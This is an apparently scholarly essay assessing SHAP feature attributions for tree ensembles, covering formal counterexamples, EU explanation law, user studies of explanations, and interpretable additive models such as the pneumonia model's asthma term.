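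A small contribution for race doesn't show that the model is fair. Interventional contributions depend partly on how the model treats impossible cases, created by combining features from different people. Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and co-workers exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated when applied to real people but behaved differently on these artificial cases, so that the explanations looked fair.

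### Irrelevant features with large contributions

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to a different inference, that a feature with a larger contribution is more important for the prediction. A set of features guarantees the prediction if fixing them at their present values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the prediction, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

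Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. A tree has two yes-or-no features, and all four cases are equally common:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the case in the top row, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and feature 2 makes no difference as long as feature 1 stays the same. The average output is 0.75. It is 1 given feature 1, and 1.25 given feature 2. The SHAP values are

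$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 1.25)\right] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1.25 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0.25.$$

The breakdown assigns zero to the feature that determines the output and the entire contribution to the irrelevant one. Létoffé and colleagues show the same pattern in a classifier with three features and in smooth models with continuous features, so it doesn't depend on the steps in a tree.

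Part of the problem in this example comes from treating the outputs as amounts. If the reader only wants to know why the output is 1 rather than another value, the developer can explain a yes-or-no version of the model that outputs 1 for the top two rows and 0 for the others. Feature 1 then gets +0.5 and feature 2 gets 0, which is the result we want.

This remedy doesn't always work. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features that is four or more, there are yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a SHAP value at least as large in magnitude as any other. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if the system is switched on and exactly one of three sensors reports a fault (the designers assume that several faults at once mean a power cut). The system is on, all the sensors are fine, and the alarm is silent. The switch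 is irrelevant here because the three healthy sensors guarantee silence whether the system is on or off. But if all 16 combinations are equally common, the base value is 0.19, each sensor contributes −0.12, and the switch contributes +0.17.

The usual reply is that SHAP values are answers to a different question. Kumar and colleagues, who are themselves critics of SHAP, describe a breakdown as a set of answers to "Why $f(x)$ rather than $E(f(x))$?" An alarm that is on is more likely to sound than one in an unknown state, and +0.17 is a reasonable measure of that difference. The sensors' contributions then more than cancel it. On this reading, nothing is wrong with the numbers, including the zero in the two-feature tree.

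If the reply is accepted, the arithmetic is correct, but users can no longer read a Shapley value near zero as "no effect", as many do. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect" on the overall hazard ratio. Someone who read the tree's zero that way would leave out the one feature that guarantees the output.

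### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva want to repair the scores by changing the game while keeping the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new ways of assigning a value to each set of features, along with a simple modification of the SHAP software. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a rule that gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit when adding it to a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction produces a set that does.

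In the two-feature tree, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the alarm, each sensor gets ⅓ and the switch gets 0. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and renaming the classes doesn't change the scores. But the scores are never negative, and they have no unit such as minutes or log-odds. A patient could learn that her blood pressure helps to guarantee a high-risk label, but not how much it raises the risk. For a numerical output, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

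Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is hard for complex models, but nuSHAP, the group's software, can instead check a sample of cases. A set then passes if no sampled case with the same values has a different prediction. This condition is much weaker than a guarantee. For example, if nobody else in the sample has exactly the patient's cholesterol level, her cholesterol alone passes because there is no other case to compare.

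Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation". Their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a well-known dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Disagreement is unsurprising because the two tools measure different things, and it doesn't show which one a particular reader needs.

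Any Shapley formula still divides one prediction among several features. Kumar and colleagues doubt that people explain things this way, and borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and only one of the mutations was needed. The guarantee rule gives temperature ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. The order agrees with that preference, but a reader can't tell from the fractions that the temperature was necessary and that one mutation would have been enough.

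### What European law asks for

The European Union has two rules relevant to explanations of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Automated credit assessment*, an EU Court of Justice press release of 27 February 2025, summarises how the Court interpreted this in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how.

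According to the Court, it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Giving her only an algorithm is not enough. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

A breakdown meets these demands only in part. The customer can see which data got credit, but the model may not have used exactly those data. A list of the features that the trees test shows more reliably which data the model used.

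The customer generally can't work out from a breakdown how a change in her data would have changed the result. A linear model with independent features is an exception, since she could usually recover the coefficients from her contributions and the averages. The Court's suggestion concerns changes in the data rather than in the customer's life, so the company can follow it by running its model again on the changed data, without a causal study.

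The other rule is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must come from the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, not from the developer.

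Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the EU AI Act's *Entry into Force and Application*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not change that date. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, notes that they move only the dates of obligations they specifically address. But they did postpone the main rules for high-risk systems in the annex, including the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. A bank might therefore argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain until December 2027.

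Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanation methods could satisfy Article 86 without additional information about the model. Their theorem doesn't settle the legal question, because Article 86 doesn't require an explanation to narrow down the set of possible models. A bank could plausibly present the largest contributions as the "main elements" of a refusal. But a rejected applicant would find it more useful to be told "your score was 480, the cutoff is 500, and with two more years at your current address it would have been 505". For a tree ensemble, computing the 505 takes a fraction of a second.

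## Do people understand a model better when shown its contributions?

Proofs can establish what feature contributions leave undetermined about a model, but readers also know their field and see many cases, so only experiments can show whether contributions help them in practice. Researchers have measured understanding by whether readers like an explanation, use it to predict the model's output, catch the model's mistakes, or make better decisions. Success on one of these measures is poor evidence of success on the others, since a doctor can find a chart clear and still follow a wrong prediction.

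### Agreement with people's own division of credit

Lundberg and Lee supported their original case for SHAP with two small experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither, and the participants divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 people read about three men who together earned one dollar for each question that the best of them got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so there were 5 dollars to divide.

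The Shapley rule gives each symptom a contribution of 1, and gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Lundberg and colleagues later ran the same kind of test for TreeExplainer, using 12 scenarios.

Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model, so their participants knew the whole rule before they divided the score. Someone reading SHAP values, by contrast, has the division and wants to learn the rule. If she sees only 2 = 0 + 1 + 1, she will expect a patient whose cough is cured to score 1. The score actually rises to 5, which the participants could have predicted only because they already knew the rule.

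The test also wouldn't work for a model as complex as the mortality ensemble. Nobody has an intuition about the right way to divide its prediction among the features, so people would have nothing to compare the contributions with.

### Predicting the model's output

A more direct test is to ask people what the model will predict. In at least one such test, a 2014 experiment by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, Shapley-based contributions significantly improved people's predictions of a model's output, according to *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019).

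The largest experiments used linear models and showed people the coefficients instead of the contributions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on New York apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, some of the 1,250 participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients and others only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

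Participants had to guess each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed best. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model guessed worst, worse even than people who saw none, although this comparison was not planned in advance. Showing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. A long sum of contributions may also be hard to use, since even a linear model with eight terms was too much for these participants.

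Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, had better results with an additive display. They gave 50 people, all with some technical training, one of several explanations of a neural network that predicts demand for rental bikes. One explanation had a curve for each feature, showing how much each value of that feature adds to the prediction. Another was a decision tree of depth 4. Both used five features, and 24 people saw one or the other:

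| Task | Additive curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mention the rise in demand at rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Work out the effect of a change in temperature | 33% | 25% |
| Catch an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The groups were so small that 33% against 8% probably means four people against one. The ranking task also favoured the curves, because Tan and colleagues based the correct ranking partly on the size of the curves. When they cut both explanations to two features, everyone shown a tree could work out the effect of a change, but only 14% of those shown curves could.

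Even so, the rush-hour result is hard to dismiss, because people with the curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon, and none of those with the deeper tree did. But a curve shows a feature's effect at every value, while a SHAP breakdown has only one number per feature. A breakdown for 8 a.m. might show that the hour adds a lot to predicted demand, but it wouldn't show the hour's effect at noon.

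To learn that, she would have to piece the model together from many breakdowns. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers, none of them technical specialists. The participants explored SHAP contributions in a spreadsheet-like display. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth, as when people believe they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Surveys that ask people whether they understood an explanation, without testing them, are therefore likely to get answers that are too favourable.

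### Catching the model's mistakes

In the apartment experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the model's coefficients corrected these prices less than people who saw only its predictions, even though the coefficients could have helped them notice that the model was multiplying an unusual number of bathrooms by a fixed amount.

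In the later experiments, when participants had to estimate the price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the coefficients became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note on the screen pointed out the apartment's strange layout, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. The most likely explanation is that people were focusing on the coefficients and didn't look closely at the apartment. A SHAP chart might distract people less because it concerns the case in front of them, but it might also hold their attention on the chart instead of the case. Either way, asking readers for their own estimate first is an easy precaution.

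Weerts and colleagues tested SHAP itself on this kind of task. Their participants judged *alerts*, which are cases that a model has classed as positive, sometimes wrongly, as a bank employee does when reviewing transactions flagged as fraud. In the first experiment, 102 students on a machine learning course judged whether a random forest had correctly classed people as earning over 50,000 dollars a year. They saw five facts about each person, along with the model's confidence and its average confidence. Each student judged ten alerts without SHAP values and then the same ten with them.

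Accuracy was 59% without the SHAP values and 61% with them. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. If anything, the order of the task should have favoured SHAP, since the students always saw the contributions on their second look at a case. In a separate round, the students reported practically the same effort with SHAP (4.81 on a nine-point scale) as without it (4.74).

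The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and a model with 13 features that predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference, but this result is much less informative. The estimated effect was 0.12 in log-odds, with a confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96, so SHAP could have about halved the odds of a correct answer or multiplied them by 2.6.

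The contributions changed how people reasoned but didn't lead to more correct answers overall. For one pupil, the number of absences had a large SHAP value, and 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. In the first experiment, one group of students noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income. This made no sense to them, so they adjusted the model's confidence upwards. Advocates hope that readers will use contributions in this way, comparing them with their own knowledge and correcting the model.

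One plausible reason is that the breakdown does not show what caused many of a model's errors. Someone may have the age, education and job of a typical high earner and still earn little. The contributions will then look sensible even though the prediction is wrong, and they will mislead readers who, like these students, take sensible contributions as a sign that the prediction is right.

### Data scientists with SHAP charts

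Contributions should work best for engineers, who know what log-odds are and want to learn about the model itself. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists working with an income model after the researchers had planted faults in its data. Five used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model, and the other six used an additive model with its own charts. All had a printed tutorial.

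| Issue | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| Possible improvements, based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features, which split the credit | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| The same employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

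Nearly all the participants found the issue for which they least needed a chart. To create the missing-ages issue, the researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Seven of the 11 participants missed it, although they were answering a question about the relationship between age and income. These counts combine users of both tools, so they don't measure the effect of SHAP alone.

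Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it, including when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced participants did so less often. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

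This complicates the success of the hospital simulation, in which a breakdown of the model's error exposed the swapped operating rooms. The people reading that plot had planted the fault and knew where to look. Kaur and colleagues' participants had to find faults that someone else had planted, which is closer to an engineer's ordinary work. They sometimes succeeded, so the charts have some use for this purpose, but people can miss a fault even when it is visible in a chart.

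### Better decisions or more confident ones

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports the most thorough test of how contributions affect people's decisions. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions, and the models were boosted trees and logistic regressions. For each case, the reviewer saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley contributions, which differed in how they treated unknown features. The reviewer then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

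None of the eight kinds made decisions significantly more accurate. Several made people more confident. The table gives the odds relative to having no explanation, so 1 means no effect:

| Treatment of unknown features | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence | Top feature computed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from other cases (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
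| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 83% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Values from similar cases with another outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |

The first row is the closest to TreeExplainer's interventional mode. Given its standard error, the explanations probably multiply the odds of a correct decision by between 0.53 and 1.09, so a large benefit is unlikely. This row also shows hardly any increase in confidence. The abstract's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore too strong for the mode many people use in TreeExplainer.

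The last column comes from a check on the computation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a model to estimate the contributions so that all eight kinds would be equally fast, then compared its estimates with a slower, more precise calculation. For two of the three kinds that raised confidence most, the estimate often ranked the wrong feature first. Reviewers apparently became more confident because of explanations that were frequently wrong about the model. TreeExplainer's exact computation would avoid that error, but the reviewers evidently couldn't detect it.

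Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Their data suggest this risk but don't demonstrate it, since a person can feel surer of a decision without having copied it from the model. They also found that the usual automatic quality measures, which resemble those in TreeExplainer's 21-metric benchmark, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or would trust. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with *lower* confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

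Some evidence is more favourable to contributions when they are combined with other tools. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), 30 people checked a random forest's predictions of kidney injury for 12 patients. The screens first showed an additive breakdown, then added a curve of what the model would predict if the most important feature changed, then added Shapley values and another such curve. The paper concludes that a sequence like this may make decisions more accurate and more confident. This fits with the mathematics, since the curves show how the prediction would change if a feature changed, and a breakdown does not. We can't tell from this study what the Shapley values would have achieved alone.

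### Doctors' ratings

Most studies with doctors measure only whether they like the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports written by a language model increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6 on seven questions, and the paper warns against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit. Neither result shows whether the doctors read the contributions correctly, and an increase in trust is good only if it is warranted.

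Regular use doesn't show understanding either. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that in a hospital that introduced an AI system for nurses' shifts, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations of their schedules. Those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.46. But satisfied nurses may be more willing to look, and nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted the contributions correctly.

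*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. Members of the public and medical students felt they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. When the researchers took format into account, only Occlusion-1 shown as text still did better than SHAP shown as a chart. The participants seem to have preferred text to charts, whichever method produced the numbers.

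Interviews are more useful for studying domain meaning. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, the interviewees liked SHAP for a quick overview of a patient's risk. But the units were unclear to them at first, and they wanted to see the normal range of each measurement. Eight of them asked for a combination of explanations, for instance SHAP by default and what-if scenarios for predictions that seemed doubtful. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (2022), an earlier survey on a system for patients with the nerve disease ALS, similarly concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. Here doctors noticed roughly the same gaps that Kovalerchuk and colleagues had pointed out in the diagram.

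Would filling the gaps change what doctors do? Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to make decisions about ordering blood before an operation, first on their own and then with a computer's recommendation. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical terms. The main measure was the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the recommendation:

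$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{first answer}}.$$

On average, doctors moved 50% of the way from their first choice to the computer's recommendation when they saw the recommendation alone, 61% when they also saw SHAP, and 73% when they saw both SHAP and the clinical explanation. If a doctor had first chosen 2 units of blood and the computer recommended 6, these averages would correspond to final orders of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 units.

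The clinical explanation therefore added about as much as the SHAP chart had. This supports Kovalerchuk and colleagues' view that doctors want reasons in their own language. No group had the clinical explanation without the chart, so the chart might add nothing when the clinical explanation is present.

But the weight of advice measures only how far doctors move toward a recommendation, so a doctor who moves all the way to a wrong one scores 1, the same as a doctor who moves all the way to a right one. To test whether the explanations improve decisions, a study would have to include recommendations known to be wrong and compute the weight separately for those. A useful explanation would raise the weight for right recommendations and lower it for wrong ones. If the weight rose for both, the clinical wording would only have made doctors more likely to follow the computer, whether or not it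 was right.

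## Does a model that is itself a sum avoid the problem?

TreeExplainer uses a sum to describe a model that usually isn't one. In an additive model, the sum is the model: the developer fits one function per feature, and the prediction is their total. Nobody has to choose how to treat unknown features or how to divide joint effects, because each contribution is already a term in the formula. The general form is the *generalized additive model*, or GAM:

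$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M).$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome. The link function $g$ sets the scale on which the terms add up, usually log-odds if the outcome is yes or no. The common types of additive model differ mainly in the shapes they allow for each $f$:

| Model | Shape of each feature's function |
|---|---|
| Linear model | a straight line |
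| Scorecard | a few steps, rounded to whole points, as in clinical point scores |
| Classic GAM | a smooth curve |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | many fine steps |

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, describe an EBM as an ensemble of boosted trees in which each tree tests only one feature. The algorithm goes through the features in turn, adds a small tree for each to correct some of the remaining error, and repeats the cycle many times. The trees for age, for example, add up to one stepped curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps.

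### One curve and one patient

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published a model of this kind for the risk of dying from pneumonia. They describe its age curve in log-odds. The last column below converts the curve into risks for a patient whose other terms cancel out, starting from a risk of 10%:

| Age | Age term | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
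| 70 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 11.9% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

A breakdown for an 82-year-old would show only the +0.20 for age. By Bordt and von Luxburg's result, SHAP would return the same number if the model had no pair terms. With the curve, her doctor can also see that the term would be zero at 70, that it rises steeply up to 86, and that age makes no difference below 50. But the model has pair terms for age with cancer and age with breathing rate, so a complete answer for another age would include those.

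The curve has a value at every point, even where there are no patients. Caruana and colleagues noticed this in the curve for heart rate. In the records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that it was normal or unmeasured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model still assigns a risk to a patient with a recorded rate of 80, but no data support that risk. Caruana and colleagues recommend putting a histogram under each curve, which would warn the reader about such gaps.

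### The asthma term

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were at high risk and needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. But a less accurate program, which learned logical rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma *lowered* the risk of death.

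Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recounts in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked doctors about the pattern. The doctors thought it was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma and pneumonia had probably gone straight into hospital, often into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their death rate.

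The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing. The team knew several ways to correct that, but couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, the networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had received extra care. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had the same fault, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

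Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model used 46 features and 10 pairs of features. The asthma term was again negative. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed and which may have the same cause. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846.

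Anyone could read the asthma term, but the reason for it wasn't in the model or the data. Doctors supplied the reason from what they knew about hospital admissions. Whether the term is a fault also depends on the user. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, describes the unedited model as suitable for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

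The repair also takes domain knowledge. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as having no effect, which the doctors don't believe. Making it positive requires an effect size that is hard to estimate from the data, because few asthmatics went without intensive care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could shift part of its effect to related features such as chronic lung disease.

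SHAP values for a tree ensemble would probably have shown the asthma pattern too, since the values for asthma would have been negative for most asthmatics. The additive model is easier to repair because the asthma effect is in one term, or a few if asthma also appears in pairwise terms. In an ensemble, the effect is spread over branches that also test other features.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

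If two features are always equal in the data, the formulas $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ make identical predictions. But $x_2$ has no effect in the first, raises the output in the second and lowers it in the third. Real features are rarely identical, but when they are correlated, different curves can still give similar predictions, and the training algorithm determines which curves the reader sees.

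Chang and colleagues show how much this can matter with COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They fitted GAMs with several algorithms, and six of them had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. A GAM with smooth curves showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM that picks the most useful feature at each step showed almost none. The effect of length of stay also differed, from none in one model to a strong increase in predicted risk in another.

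An algorithm that prefers a few strong features can pick up the effect of race through correlated ones, so an auditor who saw only the second model might wrongly conclude that race plays no part. To find possible bias, Chang and colleagues therefore prefer algorithms that spread the effect over many features, such as the ordinary EBM. They don't claim that the EBM's curves are causally correct.

In the intensive care records that Chang and colleagues studied, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. They suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The dips alone are therefore weak evidence for the treatment explanation, though it may be right.

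### Long models and unfamiliar units

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a patient expert could work through. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000. They didn't try to examine them all. Instead, they showed the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients, which is essentially the chart a SHAP user sees. Hardly anyone will inspect the other terms, even though they are available.

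Individual terms can also be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms of EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms.

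The model's terms are in log-odds, as in many SHAP breakdowns. For one patient in the readmission study, the six largest terms add up to just over 1.5. Caruana and colleagues write that these terms triple the odds of readmission, but adding 1.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the model's developers can make this mistake, a doctor can't be expected to convert log-odds in her head.

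Huber and colleagues object that GAMs, too, add unlike quantities. A GAM's curves address part of this objection, since a doctor can compare the shape of "risk by age" with what she knows. But the curves don't give the total, which is in log-odds, any meaning it didn't already have.

### Straight lines fitted to curved data

Lundberg and colleagues argue that a simple model can be *less* interpretable than a complex one if its form doesn't fit the data. They tested this with the real features of the people in their mortality dataset and simulated outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. With $a$ and $b$ as rescaled versions of the two, the log-odds were

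$$(1.265\,a + 0.0233) + (1-p)(0.388\,b - 0.325) + p\,(1.714\,b^2 - 1).$$

Risk changes in a straight line with body mass index when $p$ is 0 and follows a U-shape when $p$ is 1, with higher risk for both thin and heavy people. Lundberg and colleagues raised $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step, they trained a linear logistic regression and boosted trees on all the features, then added up the absolute SHAP values of the features that did not affect the outcome.

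The trees relied on age and body mass index throughout. The linear model put more weight on irrelevant features as the curve became more pronounced. It couldn't fit a U-shaped curve using body mass index alone, but it could partly approximate the curve using other features that have a curved relationship with body mass index, which made it slightly more accurate. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the trees are preferable even when both models predict equally well.

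This is a good argument against reading the coefficients of a badly fitting linear model as facts about the world, but it has little bearing on additive models in general. The simulated log-odds are the sum of a line for age and a curve for body mass index, so a GAM could represent them exactly, but the experiment didn't include one. A fairer test of GAMs would simulate an interaction, which a GAM without pair terms couldn't represent. Such a GAM might then give weight to irrelevant features in the same way.

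### Rules in place of a sum

Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose to get rid of the sum. They replace a linear boundary between two classes with a staircase, and turn each step into a logical rule. Suppose a model grades the size and shape of cells from 0 to 10 and calls a sample malignant if size + shape > 10. Five steps give these rules:

| If size is between | the sample is malignant if shape is above |
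|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 9 |
| 2 and 4 | 7 |
| 4 and 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 8 | 3 |
| 8 and 10 | 1 |

For a sample with size 7 and shape 5, the doctor sees only the fourth rule. It uses the clinic's own measurements and contains no sum, and she can see from it how much each value could vary without changing the result.

The rules only approximate the original model, and a closer match needs more of them. A sample with size 6.5 and shape 3.2 adds up to 9.7, so the original model classifies it as benign, but the fourth rule classifies it as malignant. The staircase and the line classify 5% of the square differently, and reducing this to 1% takes 25 rules. The number of rules also grows quickly with the number of features. With five ranges per feature, three features need up to 25 rules and nine need up to 390,625. Kovalerchuk and colleagues admit that the set "can be quite large" and suggest generating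 only the rule that a new case needs.

Real cases fill only a small part of the space, so the numbers are much lower in practice. Huber and colleagues used 26 rules to reproduce a linear model's classifications of 683 breast cancer cases with nine features. But 13 of those rules covered just one case each, and a rule that fits one patient is more a record of that patient than a reason for the classification. For a dataset of radar signals, they needed 45 rules, 27 of which covered single cases.

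Snyder and colleagues instead learn rules directly from the data and then simplify them. On the same breast cancer data, this left about 10 rules and 28 conditions, where an earlier version had averaged 37.7 rules and 339.3 conditions. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.6%, close to a random forest's 96.9%. When a new case matches none of the rules, the program takes a vote among the most similar past cases.

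Expressing a result as rules in domain terms doesn't give a reason to accept it. In the staircase, the cut-offs at 6 and 8 come from the width of the steps, and the thresholds for shape come from the sum that the rules were supposed to replace. A doctor who doubts that size and shape should be added has no better reason to trust the fourth rule. The asthma pattern also first appeared as a logical rule in plain medical language.

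### Readable models or explained black boxes?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that people should use them from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice, instead of explaining black boxes. She also argued that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. She rejected the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite her on this point.

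TreeExplainer's sums match the model's output, but only for the case at hand. Rudin's argument still applies to anyone who wants to know about other cases, because the sum isn't a model they could use for those. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) centre *Aligned explanations in neural networks* on a similar distinction, between explanations from which the model builds its prediction, which they want, and methods such as SHAP, which they regard as rationalising a prediction afterwards. But their experiments show that building the prediction from a sum isn't enough. One of their networks multiplied each pixel of an image by a coefficient and added up the results. It classified shapes accurately, but its coefficients were hardly better than chance at marking where the shapes were.

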